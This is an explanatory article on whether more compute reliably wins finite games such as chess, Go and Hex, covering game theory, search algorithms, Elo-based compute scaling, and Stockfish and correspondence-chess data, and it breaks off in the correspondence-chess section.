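# Does extra compute reliably win finite strategic contests? Evidence from chess, Go and other games

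## Finite games, Elo ratings and what a compute advantage should buy

Chess, Go, checkers and Hex are turn-based strategy games for two players that end in a win or, in some of them, a draw. People have written programs to play such games since about 1950, and the best programs now outplay the best humans at all four. Programmers noticed early on that a program plays better on a faster machine or with more time. Games are a good place to study compute, the amount of calculation a player can carry out, as a resource in a contest. The rules stay the same, the result is clear, and two programs can play each other thousands of times while an experimenter varies how much compute each one gets.

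Search compute is the compute a program uses to choose moves during a game, measured in seconds per move or positions examined. Training compute is the compute used beforehand to produce the program's neural network. Whether a player with more of either can count on winning depends on how close the opponent already is to perfect play and how quickly strength grows with compute in that game.

### Why every finite game has a value

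Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player facing one or two stones wins by taking them all. A player facing three loses, because either move leaves the opponent with one or two. Four and five are wins, because the player can leave three. Six is a loss, and the pattern continues for a pile of any size. Someone who moves second from a pile of six and always leaves a multiple of three will win, however much compute the opponent has.

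The same method of working back from the end applies to any finite game in which both players see the whole position and there is no element of chance. A finite game has fixed rules, finitely many positions and a guaranteed end. We first label every final position as a win for one side, a win for the other or a draw. We then step back to the positions whose continuations all have labels. If the player to move can reach a position labelled as a win for them, the current position is also a win for them. If they can't reach a win but can reach a draw, it is a draw. Otherwise it is a loss. Since every line of play ends, the labels eventually reach the starting position, whose label is the game value, the result when both sides play perfectly. Chess qualifies because its rules allow a draw when positions repeat, or when many moves pass without a capture or a pawn move.

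Textbooks call this result Zermelo's theorem. According to Schwalbe and Walker's *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (1997), Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess defined what it means for a position to be winning, but dealt mostly with how long the win could take. He argued that it never takes more moves than there are positions, because a winner who met the same position twice could have played the later move the first time. Dénes König noticed that the proof covered only a loser who keeps repeating the same replies, and László Kalmár closed this gap in 1928–29. Kalmár also gave the clear modern statement that every position is a win for A, a win for B, or a draw in which each side can avoid losing. Backward induction, which textbooks often credit to Zermelo, seems to appear first in von Neumann and Morgenstern's work of 1944.

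Drawn positions matter most for contests of compute. If a position is drawn and it is a player's turn, at least one move keeps the draw, because otherwise the position would be labelled "lost". If it is the opponent's turn, no move reaches a position that the opponent wins, because then too the position would be labelled "lost" for the player. A player who always picks a drawing move therefore never enters a lost position, and since the game must end, it ends in a draw or better. This holds whatever the opponent's ability. In Kalmár's wording, as Schwalbe and Walker translate it, the non-losing method "depends only on the game". An opponent with a billion times the compute can set harder problems, but it cannot force a win.

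A perfect strategy can exist without anyone being able to compute it. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) puts the number of possible positions at about 10^18 in checkers, 10^47 in chess and 10^170 in Go. Checkers was just small enough for researchers to solve, and perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The full calculation for chess would take around 3 × 10^30 years at a billionth of a second per position. Players of the larger games therefore rely on approximations, which improve with more compute.

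### How programs turn compute into better moves

Most chess programs look ahead by listing their own moves, the opponent's replies, their answers to those and so on to some depth. They score the final positions with an evaluation function, a quick estimate of who stands better, then work backwards much as in the pile of stones, taking the highest score on their own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. With w moves available at each turn, a search d turns deep reaches w^d end positions, a number that grows exponentially with depth. Alpha-beta search finds the same answer with less work. Suppose the opponent's replies to one move would leave the program with 3 points or 6, so the move is worth 3. If the first reply to another move leaves only 2, the program can drop that move without checking the other replies, because it is worth at most 2. By the formula Plaat gives for the smallest search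 that still settles the value, a tree with ten moves per turn and six turns needs only 1,999 of its million end positions. In the best case, then, the same effort reaches about twice as deep. This depends on trying the best move first, which strong programs do at more than nine positions in ten. The program searches one turn deep, then two, then three, until its time runs out, so extra compute lets it search deeper and find threats that lay beyond its previous depth.

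Monte Carlo tree search spends its effort unevenly. It builds a tree of moves one position at a time, in repeated passes of four steps. The program follows the most promising moves down from the current position, adds a new position at the bottom, estimates who wins from there, and updates the win and visit counts of every position along the path. The original method made its estimate by playing random moves to the end of the game. A common rule for "most promising" picks the move with the highest value of

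w/n + c √(ln N / n)

where w is the number of wins recorded for the move, n its visits, N the visits to the position above it, and c a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. The left-hand term favours moves that have done well and the right-hand term favours moves with few trials. After one win with one move and one loss with another, and c set to 1, the two score 1.83 and 0.83, so the winner gets the next visit; but the neglected move's score creeps up until its turn comes. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proved in 2006 that this rule eventually converges on the true game value. "Eventually" can be a very long time, and a search with a limited budget can overlook a refutation down a path it has hardly visited.

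Self-play training shifts much of the computation to before the game. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program by the AI company DeepMind, began with no knowledge of good play. In each round it played 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 passes of tree search for every move. Search finds better moves than the network would choose unaided, so the next version of the network trained on the moves and results of those games, and the improved network made the next round of search stronger. According to Plaat, after three days and 4.9 million games the program had overtaken the original AlphaGo, which had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1. The program can then search much less during a match, because the network is already good at picking out which moves to examine.

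The number of positions a player must evaluate grows exponentially with the number of turns it looks ahead. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives an example in which each turn has ten possible moves, so looking four turns ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means evaluating 1,000,000. If each additional turn of depth adds about the same amount of strength, then strength rises by about the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. Experiments have found roughly this pattern in trained players too, although a simple count of positions doesn't explain it there.

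### From ratings to results

To say how much strength a tenfold increase buys, one needs a scale. The usual one comes from Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master whose system American chess players adopted in 1960. Each player has a number. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 gives 76%, and 400 gives 91%, or odds of ten to one. Ratings come from results: after each game the loser hands points to the winner, and more of them if the result was a surprise. Only differences count. Adding 1,000 points to everyone in a pool of players would change no prediction, so a rating of 3500 in one pool need not match 3500 in another.

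Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, show how to get from here to a rule about compute. Suppose a player gains a Elo points with every tenfold increase. A player with compute C1 then leads an opponent with compute C2, and the same program otherwise, by

D = a × log10(C1/C2)

Put this into Elo's formula. The term 10^(−D/400) becomes (C2/C1)^(a/400). Writing k for a/400, and multiplying top and bottom by C1^k, gives

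E = C1^k / (C1^k + C2^k)

The number k is the compute exponent. Only the ratio of the two budgets matters, so a player with 20 units of compute against an opponent's 10 should do exactly as well as one with 20 million against 10 million.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) describes a toy game, pointed out by Paul Christiano, that helps explain k. Each player draws as many random numbers as they have compute, and the highest number wins. Every number is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability C1/(C1 + C2). This is the formula above with k equal to 1, and a player with twice the opponent's compute wins two games in three. With k above 1, doubling a player's compute has the effect of more than doubling their draws, while with k well below 1, most of the extra compute is wasted.

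Measured values of k vary a good deal. Jones found about 500 Elo per tenfold increase in training compute for Hex, and Thompson and colleagues found 242 across the history of chess programs. The table adds the toy game and a slow case that gains only 20 Elo per doubling of compute.

| Elo gain per tenfold compute | k | Expected score with 2× | With 10× | With 100× | Compute ratio for a 99% score |
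|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (Hex) | 1.25 | 70% | 95% | 99.7% | 40 |
| 400 (toy game) | 1 | 67% | 91% | 99% | 99 |
| 242 (chess programs) | 0.605 | 60% | 80% | 94% | 2,000 |
| 66 (20 per doubling) | 0.166 | 53% | 59% | 68% | 10^12 |

The last column is calculated from the Elo gap that a 99% score implies. A 99% score means odds of 99 to 1, which corresponds to a gap of 400 × log10(99), or 798 Elo. At 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, gaining 798 Elo takes 10^(798/500), or about 40 times the compute. At 242 Elo per tenfold increase, it takes 10^(798/242), or about 2,000 times. At 20 Elo per doubling, it takes nearly 40 doublings, or about a trillion times the compute.

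Even where extra compute works well, a near-certain win takes much more of it than a likely one. A 90% score in Hex needs about six times the opponent's compute, and a 99% score needs 40 times. In the chess row, the requirement rises from 38 times to 2,000. Small differences in k also matter more than they appear to, because the ratio required for a 99% score is 99^(1/k), so halving k squares it.

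Some evidence supports the formula for trained players. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports power laws of this kind in Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers, though in some of these games they hold over only part of the range. But k depends on the program, the game and how the compute is used, so a value measured in training runs can't be used to predict the gain from more computation during a game.

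### Where the formula stops working

Taken literally, the formula implies that a player with enough compute will beat any opponent. Zermelo's theorem rules that out. A player who already plays perfectly gains nothing from more compute, so the curve of Elo against compute must eventually flatten.

In experiments on small games, ratings stop climbing steadily as players approach perfect play. Neumann and Gros compared their Connect Four players with a solver that plays perfectly. Ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of network size until the players came within about ten Elo of the solver, where the trend broke. Jones could set the rating of perfect play at zero because a program that plays perfectly on small Hex boards already existed. The curve fitted to the results is flat where training is too short to produce anything better than random moves, then rises steadily until it abruptly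 flattens at zero.

Let C* be the compute at which a player becomes perfect. Compute above C* adds nothing, so the formula should use C* in place of any larger budget. With k at 1.25, an opponent who has a tenth of C* will score at least 5% however much compute the other side uses. An opponent with half of C* will score 30%. An opponent who has reached C* will score 50%, so even a thousandfold advantage, which can be decisive between two weak players, makes no difference.

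How two perfect players reach that 50% depends on the game. If perfect play leads to a draw, they draw every time. If the first player can force a win, as in Hex, whoever moves first wins, which is why Jones gave each program the first move in half its games.

Nobody knows the highest Elo rating possible in chess. ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* discusses a rough figure of 4000 on the human scale for a machine that is essentially unbeatable. There may be no single right figure. Kenneth Regan, in course notes at the University at Buffalo, asks what "perfect play" means before asking what rating it would have. A drawn position often offers several moves that keep the draw, and one may set a trap while another leads to an uneventful draw. Two players who always keep the draw are both perfect and would do equally well against a perfect opponent, but the one that sets traps will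 win more games against ordinary opponents and end up with the higher rating.

### Three meanings of "reliably wins"

People who say that the stronger side reliably wins may mean that it rarely loses, that it scores above half over many games, or that it is almost certain to win any single game. These require very different amounts of compute, and the expected score doesn't distinguish them because it is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw.

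Two matches in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) show how similar scores can come from very different mixes of wins, draws and losses. AlphaZero, a self-taught program, played 100 games of chess against the program Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It also played 100 games of Go against AlphaGo Zero, winning 60 and losing 40, with no draws. Counting a draw as half a win, it scored 64% in chess and 60% in Go. Someone who needed to avoid losing would much prefer the chess result, while someone who needed to win one particular game would be better off with the Go result, despite the 40% chance of losing. According to the paper, the many draws in top-level chess also compress the Elo scale compared with Go or the Japanese game shogi, so a modest rating gap in chess can hide a large difference in how often each side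 makes mistakes.

Scoring above half is the easiest kind of reliability to achieve, because even a small advantage will almost certainly win a long enough match, as long as the opponent is still below the ceiling. Suppose that games are independent and have no draws, and that the side with double the compute should have about a 98% chance of finishing ahead. The match must then last around 20 games if a tenfold increase in compute adds 500 Elo, about 90 if it adds 242 Elo, and about 1,200 if each doubling adds 20 Elo.

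An expected score of 99% more or less guarantees a win in a single game, since the chance of losing is at most 1% and the chance of winning is at least 98%. Lower scores guarantee much less. A score of 64% is compatible with winning anywhere from 28% to 64% of the games, and the chess match was at the bottom of that range. If a game is a draw with perfect play, the weaker side can also prevent a win without playing as well as the stronger side, as long as it avoids mistakes that lose the game.

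### Players who beat each other in a circle

All these numbers rest on the assumption that one rating per player is enough. This requires results to be transitive: if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard exception. Elo has the stronger requirement that rating differences add up. If A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200, A must score 91% against C. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) gives examples of games with a clear order of strength in which results don't add up this way, and Elo can then rank the players incorrectly.

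Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that whenever the rating gaps implied by each pair's results don't add up, the ratings depend on who plays whom. Their proof uses players who meet only along a chain, and three players are enough to show the problem. Suppose A scores 76% against B, B scores 76% against C, and C scores 76% against A. If all three meet equally often, they end up with equal ratings. If A and C never meet, A ends up 400 points above C, and Elo's formula predicts that A would score 91% against C, when the true figure is 24%. More games between the same pairs would make this prediction more precise but would not correct it.

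This happens with real players. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found rock-paper-scissors cycles in records of human games from each of two online chess servers, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites similar failures among Go programs. The compute rule can hold despite some cycles. Jones worried that they might have distorted the Hex ratings, and so rated every program again by its results against a single top player. The curves were noisier but kept their shape, with a gain of about 600 Elo per tenfold increase in compute instead of 500. That check covered only one family of programs, all trained in the same way. If an opponent is built to exploit a particular player's weakness, a rating gap measured against other players may not predict the result.

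## Chess: the gain from deeper search and more thinking time

Chess programmers have measured the value of extra compute for more than forty years, mostly by having a program play a copy of itself that searches deeper or thinks longer. The copy with more compute nearly always scores higher, but the size of its lead depends on how much compute the two sides had to begin with. In one set of matches, doubling the search added 335 Elo when the program examined about 4,000 positions per move, and 14 Elo when it examined almost nine million.

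### One ply deeper

Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, ran the best-known early experiments around 1980 with his chess machine Belle. Belle played twenty-game matches against an identical copy that searched one ply (a single move by one side) deeper. At three plies it scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply copy, and at four plies it scored 5½ against the five-ply copy. By Elo's formula, those scores correspond to rating gaps of about 240 and 170 points. Thompson then played every depth from four to nine plies against every other. Over the whole range, an extra ply added roughly 200 Elo, although the gain per ply shrank once the ratings passed 2000.

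When the search depth is fixed, neither copy has a time limit, and both use the same evaluation function and search method. Converting plies into compute requires knowing how much work an extra ply adds. For a program of Belle's type, the working assumption was 5.5 times as many positions, or about two and a half doublings. Monroe Newborn had suggested a rule of thumb of 100 Elo per doubling of speed, which is equivalent to about 250 Elo per ply, 332 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, or a compute exponent k of 0.83.

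Programmers who repeated the experiment with their own programs found much the same near-straight line, although most people in the field had expected the gain to taper off. Part of the problem was that they played too few games. A score of 16 out of 20 has a 95% margin of about three points either way, which corresponds to a range of 110 to 510 Elo, so twenty games are too few to distinguish a gain of 200 from a gain of 150.

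Weak play also hides the diminishing returns from deeper search. A group at the University of Alberta argued in 1997 that these exist in chess, as they visibly do in Othello and checkers, but that programs searching nine plies or fewer make too many errors for them to show. When one program searched a ply deeper than its opponent, it kept scoring about 80%. If the shallower program makes several losing mistakes in every game, the deeper one has to catch only one or two to win, so it can keep winning even as each extra ply uncovers fewer mistakes than the last.

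Heinz's *A New Self-Play Experiment* (2000) reported diminishing returns from deeper search for the program Fritz 6, with 95% statistical confidence. In a 2013 experiment with the program Houdini at depths from 6 to 20 plies, Diogo Ferreira found an average gain of roughly 66 Elo per ply, about a third of Belle's.

Newer data help explain why the early experimenters disagreed. *Useful data*, a wiki page published by the developers of the open-source program Stockfish, gives their measurements of the gain from each ply up to the eighteenth. The gain rises and falls between 92 and 170 Elo for the first few plies, peaks at 191 for the eighth and is still 186 for the ninth. It then falls almost without interruption, to 126 for the eleventh, 76 for the fourteenth and 52 for the eighteenth. Thompson's experiments stopped at nine plies, and even a modern program shows no lasting decline up to that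 point.

Belle's plies and Stockfish's are not quite comparable, because depth has become a poor measure of compute. Belle searched every move to the stated depth, while Stockfish discards most moves early and follows a few lines well beyond the nominal depth. At depth 50, according to the Stockfish project's FAQ, version 15.1 considers about 1.5 moves per ply out of the usual 20 to 40 available. Settings also change how much work a given depth takes. When Stockfish is set to find its two best lines instead of one, it gains 46 Elo at a fixed depth of 18, because it has to examine more positions to reach that depth. Under a fixed clock, the same setting lowers its rating by 97 Elo.

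### Sixty years of chess programs

Neil Thompson of MIT and his colleagues derived their figure of 242 Elo per tenfold increase in compute from chess programs dating from 1957 to 2019. They measured compute in positions examined per second. They took ratings from games against humans up to 2006 and from the World Computer Chess Championship after that, when no human could give the programs a useful test. Across 31 programs, a straight-line fit of rating to the logarithm of speed accounts for 88% of the variation in rating. The standard error on the slope is only 16 Elo, though a typical program still sits 180 Elo off the line. IBM's team had used a similar figure, 200 Elo per tenfold increase, to plan the hardware for Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov.

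The paper attributes the remaining 12% to factors such as better algorithms, which understates what software contributed. Hardware and programming both improved over those sixty years, so the slope in a regression on speed alone also includes the effects of better software. A program from 2000 ran faster than one from 1980, but it also had a better evaluation function and better rules for deciding which moves to skip. The paper's conclusion partly accounts for this by describing the share due to compute as implicitly including the algorithms needed to use it.

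An appendix to the paper reports a stricter test, which compares changes in speed and rating instead of their levels. If speed drives strength, larger jumps in speed should come with larger jumps in rating. On this test the slope drops to 93 Elo per tenfold increase in speed, with a standard error of 55, and speed explains 3% of the variation. The estimate of 93 could easily be too low, because individual ratings are noisy and programmers may need years to make full use of new hardware. But the historical record alone isn't enough to establish the estimate of 242. Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on engineers' experiments instead, and they name chess after 1997 as a possible exception, because spending on chess hardware fell once Deep Blue had won.

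The number of positions searched per second also depends partly on software. Stockfish has a shortcut that updates its evaluation after each move instead of recalculating it from scratch. When the Stockfish developers switched this off, the speed fell from 1.29 million positions per second to 0.70 million on the same processor, and the program lost 68 Elo. In a historical dataset, a programming improvement like this would look the same as a faster chip.

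Running one program at many speeds separates the two more cleanly. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, did this with Stockfish 8, a version from 2016. It still rated at around Kasparov's level, 2860, when it could examine only about 100,000 positions per move. Deep Blue examined 200 million per second, about two thousand times as many in one second as Stockfish 8 needed for an entire move. Hippke estimates that an ordinary home computer of 1997 could have run Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's level, which contemporary PC programs did not reach until about 2006.

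That estimate is rough, because it compares a computer rating list with human ratings and because Hippke allows for an error of a factor of a few in matching processor speeds to years. Neither problem is nearly large enough to account for a gap of several thousandfold.

### Doubling the budget, one rung at a time

Hippke's experiment also shows how the gain from extra compute changes as the budget grows. It started from a published rating of 3302 for Stockfish 8 at about 17.5 million positions per move. The program played a copy of itself with half the time, that copy played another with half its time, and so on for twelve halvings. Subtracting the rating gaps one after another from 3302 gives a rating for every budget. Hippke compared the results with a similar series for Houdini 3, a commercial program from about 2013. The table combines the steps in pairs to reduce some of the noise, and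 shows how much each program gained from searching four times as many positions.

| Positions per move (approximate) | Elo gained by Houdini 3 | Elo gained by Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 to 17,000 | 517 | 536 |
| 17,000 to 68,000 | 387 | 363 |
| 68,000 to 270,000 | 292 | 228 |
| 270,000 to 1.1 million | 249 | 175 |
| 1.1 to 4.4 million | 172 | 63 |
| 4.4 to 17.5 million | – | 34 |

For Stockfish 8, k falls from about 2.2 in the top row (the slow end) to 0.14 in the bottom row (the fast end). With four times the compute, an engine should score 96% at the slow end but only 55% at the fast end. By the formula that assumes a constant k, a near-certain win at the fast end would take many trillions of times the opponent's compute. Because k varies so much, a single value for chess is only an average.

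The bottom row is also the least certain. The result for the final doubling comes from 100 games, and if four in five of those were draws, the 95% margin would be about 30 Elo either way, twice the measured gain of 14. Matches between copies of Stockfish 9 on rebel13.nl also show the gain from doubled speed shrinking as games get longer. In *Doubling of time control*, a 2016 forum discussion, one participant fitted a curve that levels off to results for the program Komodo. Another, Laskos, estimated from the fit that the gains would end at a rating of about 3700 to 3800, where copies of Komodo would draw every game, and called this a guesstimate.

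Houdini's gains shrink more slowly than Stockfish's, and above a million positions per move the difference is almost threefold. Programs have long differed in this way. Hans Berliner once compared his program HiTech with LoTech, a version with most of its chess knowledge removed. A participant in an old Usenet discussion with Uski recalled that their curves of strength against speed were drastically different. Hippke suggests that developers tune their programs for the speeds at which they test and compete, and pay little attention to much slower speeds.

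The programs in these ladders all use alpha-beta search. Braun (2026, *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*) ran a comparable test on an AlphaZero-type program, in which a neural network guides a Monte Carlo tree search. Braun trained a small network for two and a half days on eight graphics processors, which cost $43.20 to rent, then kept the network fixed and varied only the number of searches per move. At each budget, the program played 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, limited to a fixed number of positions.

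The network had an Elo rating of 1,658 when it played its first choice without any search. With 100 searches per move it reached 2,456, which implies a 99% score against the version without search. Its rating rose to 2,925 at 1,000 searches, 3,114 at 10,000 and 3,251 at 100,000, so the three tenfold increases added 469, 189 and 137 Elo. These gaps imply that the network should score 94% with 1,000 searches against itself with 100, but only 69% with 100,000 against 10,000.

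The exact gains depend on the opponent. Braun used two strengths of Stockfish for each budget and took the rating from whichever match was closer. Using the weaker opponent throughout would give gains of 495, 245 and 179 Elo instead, but the returns shrink either way. At the larger budgets, the program also examined up to sixteen positions at once to keep the hardware busy. This makes each search slightly less well informed, so the curve may understate the strength that the same number of searches would give if run one at a time.

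Braun also made a compressed network with 13.4 times fewer parameters. With 100,000 searches per move, it rated 2,873, no better than the full network with 1,000. It ran a hundred times as many searches and, judging by the number of parameters, did about seven times as much arithmetic. More search made up for some of the smaller network's weakness, but a better evaluation reached the same strength with less computation.

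### Eight times the time

The Stockfish project's older data include a thousand games in which one copy of the engine had eight minutes per game plus 4.8 seconds per move, and the other had one minute plus 0.6 seconds. The copy with eight times as much time won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434, for a score of 78%, or an advantage of 218 Elo.

This almost guarantees that a player will not lose, but it makes the chance of winning a particular game only somewhat better than even.

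The result works out at 73 Elo per doubling, or 241 per tenfold, which matches the historical figure of 242 almost exactly, but only by coincidence. In games of ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, eight processor threads beat one thread by 327 Elo but lost by 66 Elo to a single thread with eight times the time. Adding the two margins gives a gain of about 393 Elo for eight times the time, or 435 per tenfold. The gain was little more than half as large when both sides started with six times as long.

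Extra compute often comes as more processors, which add less strength than the same multiple of thinking time. In one-minute games, eight threads beat one by 179 Elo, with 476 wins, 3 losses and 521 draws, which is 82% of the gain from eight times the thinking time. Parallel threads repeat some of each other's work, and with 64 threads Stockfish had to examine about twice as many positions to match a single thread. This inefficiency shrinks as searches get longer. The Stockfish developers extrapolate that more than 300 threads could run at 80% efficiency or better in the long games of top computer tournaments.

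A side that multiplies its processing speed without also adding memory will gain less than the time-odds figures suggest. Stockfish stores positions it has already examined so that it can reuse the results, and in four-minute games a copy with 1 megabyte of memory for this purpose was 95 Elo weaker than one with 256 megabytes.

### Three years of better software

In the most informative of these experiments, the Stockfish developers gave the extra time to an older version of the program. They matched Stockfish 14 (July 2021) against Stockfish 17 (September 2024) at equal time, then gave Stockfish 14 four, six and eight times as long, with 71,680 games at each setting.

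The games were scored in pairs. Each game pair was played from the same opening with colours swapped, and a program won the pair if it scored at least 1½ of the 2 points. Some matches began from roughly level positions and others from openings that give one side a clear advantage. If two programs are equally good at exploiting that advantage, each wins with the favoured side and the pair is tied. To win a pair, a program usually has to win with the favoured side and draw with the other. The table gives results for the one-minute games.

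| Openings | Time for Stockfish 14 | Pairs it won | Pairs it lost | Pairs tied | Its Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | Equal | 195 | 30,376 | 5,269 | −164 |
| Unbalanced | 4× | 2,046 | 19,660 | 14,134 | −88 |
| Unbalanced | 8× | 4,315 | 13,822 | 17,703 | −46 |
| Balanced | Equal | 131 | 13,475 | 22,234 | −72 |
| Balanced | 4× | 436 | 4,314 | 31,090 | −19 |
| Balanced | 8× | 722 | 2,169 | 32,949 | −7 |

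From balanced openings, Stockfish 14 lost three pairs of games to Stockfish 17 for every one it won, even with eight times the thinking time. But 92% of the pairs were tied, so Stockfish 17 scored only 51%, a lead of 7 Elo. With the same time odds and unbalanced openings, its lead was 46 Elo. At equal time, it was 164 or 72 Elo, depending on the openings.

Both figures are correct. A small error in a level position usually still leaves the game a draw, but the same error near the border between a draw and a win changes the result, so unbalanced openings turn more of the difference in skill into points. In an example from the Stockfish FAQ, a player who wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79 is clearly better than the opponent, but the score implies a lead of just 60 Elo.

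The ratio of pairs lost to pairs won hardly depends on whether the openings are balanced. With four times as much thinking time as Stockfish 17, Stockfish 14 lost 9.6 pairs for each one it won from unbalanced openings and 9.9 from balanced ones. With eight times as much, it lost 3.2 and 3.0. The developers use this ratio, counting 2–0 pairs double, to calculate a rating called normalised game pair Elo. On that scale, when Stockfish 14 has eight times as much time, Stockfish 17 leads by 50 points from unbalanced openings and 48 from balanced ones.

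They also convert the gap into "equivalent time odds", the multiple of time that the weaker program needs for the match to finish level. This measure is useful because a level match is level on any scale. In ten-second games the multiple is about 6. When Stockfish 14 had eight times as long in those games, it overtook its successor, winning 5,111 game pairs and losing 2,209 from balanced openings. In one-minute games the multiple rises to about 16. This is a short extrapolation, since the developers tested only up to eight times as long there. Going from four times to eight closed about half of the remaining gap on the game-pair scale, and another doubling would close the rest if it gained as much.

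So three years and two months of development improved Stockfish in one-minute games as much as a sixteenfold increase in compute. Thompson and colleagues found that the compute used by chess programs had grown by 38% a year on average, and at that rate it would have grown 2.8-fold over the same period. Software has recently contributed more than compute to progress in chess, and a player with a few times more compute but a program three years out of date would probably lose to one with a current program.

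Extra time is worth less in longer games, and Stockfish 17 also gains more from it than Stockfish 14 does. At equal time, Stockfish 17's lead on the game-pair scale was 185 points in ten-second games from unbalanced openings and 221 points in one-minute games. Giving both programs more time therefore makes it harder for Stockfish 14 to close the gap with a time advantage.

### The record up to Stockfish 18

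Computer Chess Index (2026) rates the successive versions at short, long and very long time controls.

| Version | Released | Short | Long | Very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 11 | January 2020 | 3158 | 3383 | 3440 |
| Stockfish 12 | September 2020 | 3326 | 3488 | 3530 |
| Stockfish 14 | July 2021 | 3409 | 3556 | 3563 |
| Stockfish 17 | September 2024 | 3522 | 3617 | 3638 |
| Stockfish 17.1 | March 2025 | 3524 | 3627 | 3646 |
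| Stockfish 18 | January 2026 | 3553 | 3627 | 3665 |

In six years Stockfish gained 395 Elo in short games, 244 in long ones and 225 in very long ones. A large part of this gain came with a single release, Stockfish 12, which replaced much of the hand-written evaluation with a small neural network. Since Stockfish 17, the gains at the same three game lengths have been 31, 10 and 27 Elo.

Even when ratings grow more slowly, a new version can still clearly beat its predecessor. The Stockfish project announced that version 14 won four times as many game pairs as it lost against the previous version. For version 17.1, the developers reported nearly twice as many wins as losses in game pairs and a gain of up to 20 Elo. The index shows gains of 2, 10 and 8 Elo for the same step.

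Better software also searches fewer positions to reach a given depth. From the starting position, Stockfish 10 searches about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 49. This exaggerates the improvement, since the newer version reaches that depth partly by skipping more moves. Game results give a more modest comparison. In five-second games from unbalanced openings, 20% more thinking time added 38 Elo to Stockfish 7, while Stockfish 15 was 628 Elo stronger than Stockfish 7 at equal time. If every further 20% added the same 38 Elo, Stockfish 7 would need about twenty times as long to catch up, but it would need more than that because the gains shrink as thinking time grows.

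Some of the improvement in software comes from compute. Stockfish's developers train its evaluation network on graphics processors, and they typically play tens of thousands of games to measure a small difference in strength. A player who downloads Stockfish gets the benefit of this work without having to repeat it. If two rivals had to develop their programs separately, the one with more compute could also use it to build better software.

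### Why matches between copies can flatter compute

Most of these figures come from a program playing itself. Two copies evaluate positions in the same way and miss the same features, so the one with more time can find nearly everything its opponent finds, and more. Against an unrelated program, some losses come from positions that the program misevaluates at every depth it can reach, and more time doesn't prevent those losses. Extra compute should therefore gain less against an unrelated program than against a copy. When gains are added up over a series of self-play matches at increasing levels of compute, any exaggeration in them would add up too.

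The Stockfish data give only mixed support for the idea that self-play exaggerates the gain from extra time. With 20% more time, Stockfish 15 gained 32 Elo against itself and 25 in a round-robin with eight other versions. Stockfish 7, by contrast, gained less against itself (33) than in the round-robin (38). The margins of error are 4 to 8 Elo, so these differences don't show a clear pattern. The round-robin also included only versions of Stockfish, so it didn't test the gain against unrelated engines.

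The difference is larger in one-minute games from unbalanced openings. When the developers disabled the evaluation shortcut, the engine lost 68 Elo against an otherwise identical copy, which corresponds to 76 Elo per doubling of speed. Stockfish 14 gained about 38 Elo per doubling against Stockfish 17 as its time rose fourfold. But it began that match 164 Elo behind, where an extra half-point is harder to get, and it is a different version from the one with the disabled shortcut. Those differences may explain as much of the gap between 76 and 38 as self-play does. The self-play figures are best treated as the upper end of the likely range when predicting results against an independent opponent.

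### Why the gains shrink

As a program gets stronger, a deeper search more often confirms the move it had already chosen. There are fewer mistakes left to correct, and fewer of those lose half a point. Endgame tables, which list the correct result of every position with six or fewer pieces, show this effect in the endgame. Consulting them added 16 Elo to Stockfish 9 and 3 Elo to Stockfish 15. Over 50,000 games, they made no measurable difference to Stockfish 17.1, whose own search now handles these endings well enough without them.

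Draws reduce the gains further by compressing the rating scale. The matches between Stockfish 14 and 17 let us roughly separate the two effects. From balanced openings, each of the first two doublings of Stockfish 14's time was worth 49 Elo in ten-second games and 26 Elo in one-minute games, a fall of 46%. On the game-pair scale, which counts only pairs with a winner, the gain fell from 66 points to 52, or 21%. From unbalanced openings, the gain fell by 39% in Elo and 15% on the game-pair scale.

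More than half of the apparent loss of value between the two speeds therefore comes from the increase in ties. When Stockfish 14 had eight times the time, the two programs tied 80% of the game pairs from balanced openings in ten-second games and 92% in one-minute games.

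## Draws at the top of chess, and checkers as a solved draw

Correspondence chess players at the highest level now draw almost every game. They average about five days per move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines, opening databases and endgame tables. In the ICCF's last completed world championship final and the one now under way, nobody has lost a game by being outplayed.

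### Championship finals without a win

In the 32nd ICCF World Championship final, played from 2020 to 2022, seventeen players met each other once and drew 119 of their 136 games. Steffen Bock of Germany lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. The other sixteen players drew 116 of their 120 games against each other. The crosstable in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023) shows four players tied for first with 9 points out of 16. Jon Edwards, who won two games and drew fourteen, took the title on tie-break.

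One player outplayed another even less often than these few wins suggest. Edwards wrote in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that one of his two wins came from a clerical error. In a US Chess forum thread, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a participant ran a couple of Bock's losses through Stockfish and found the final positions were even.

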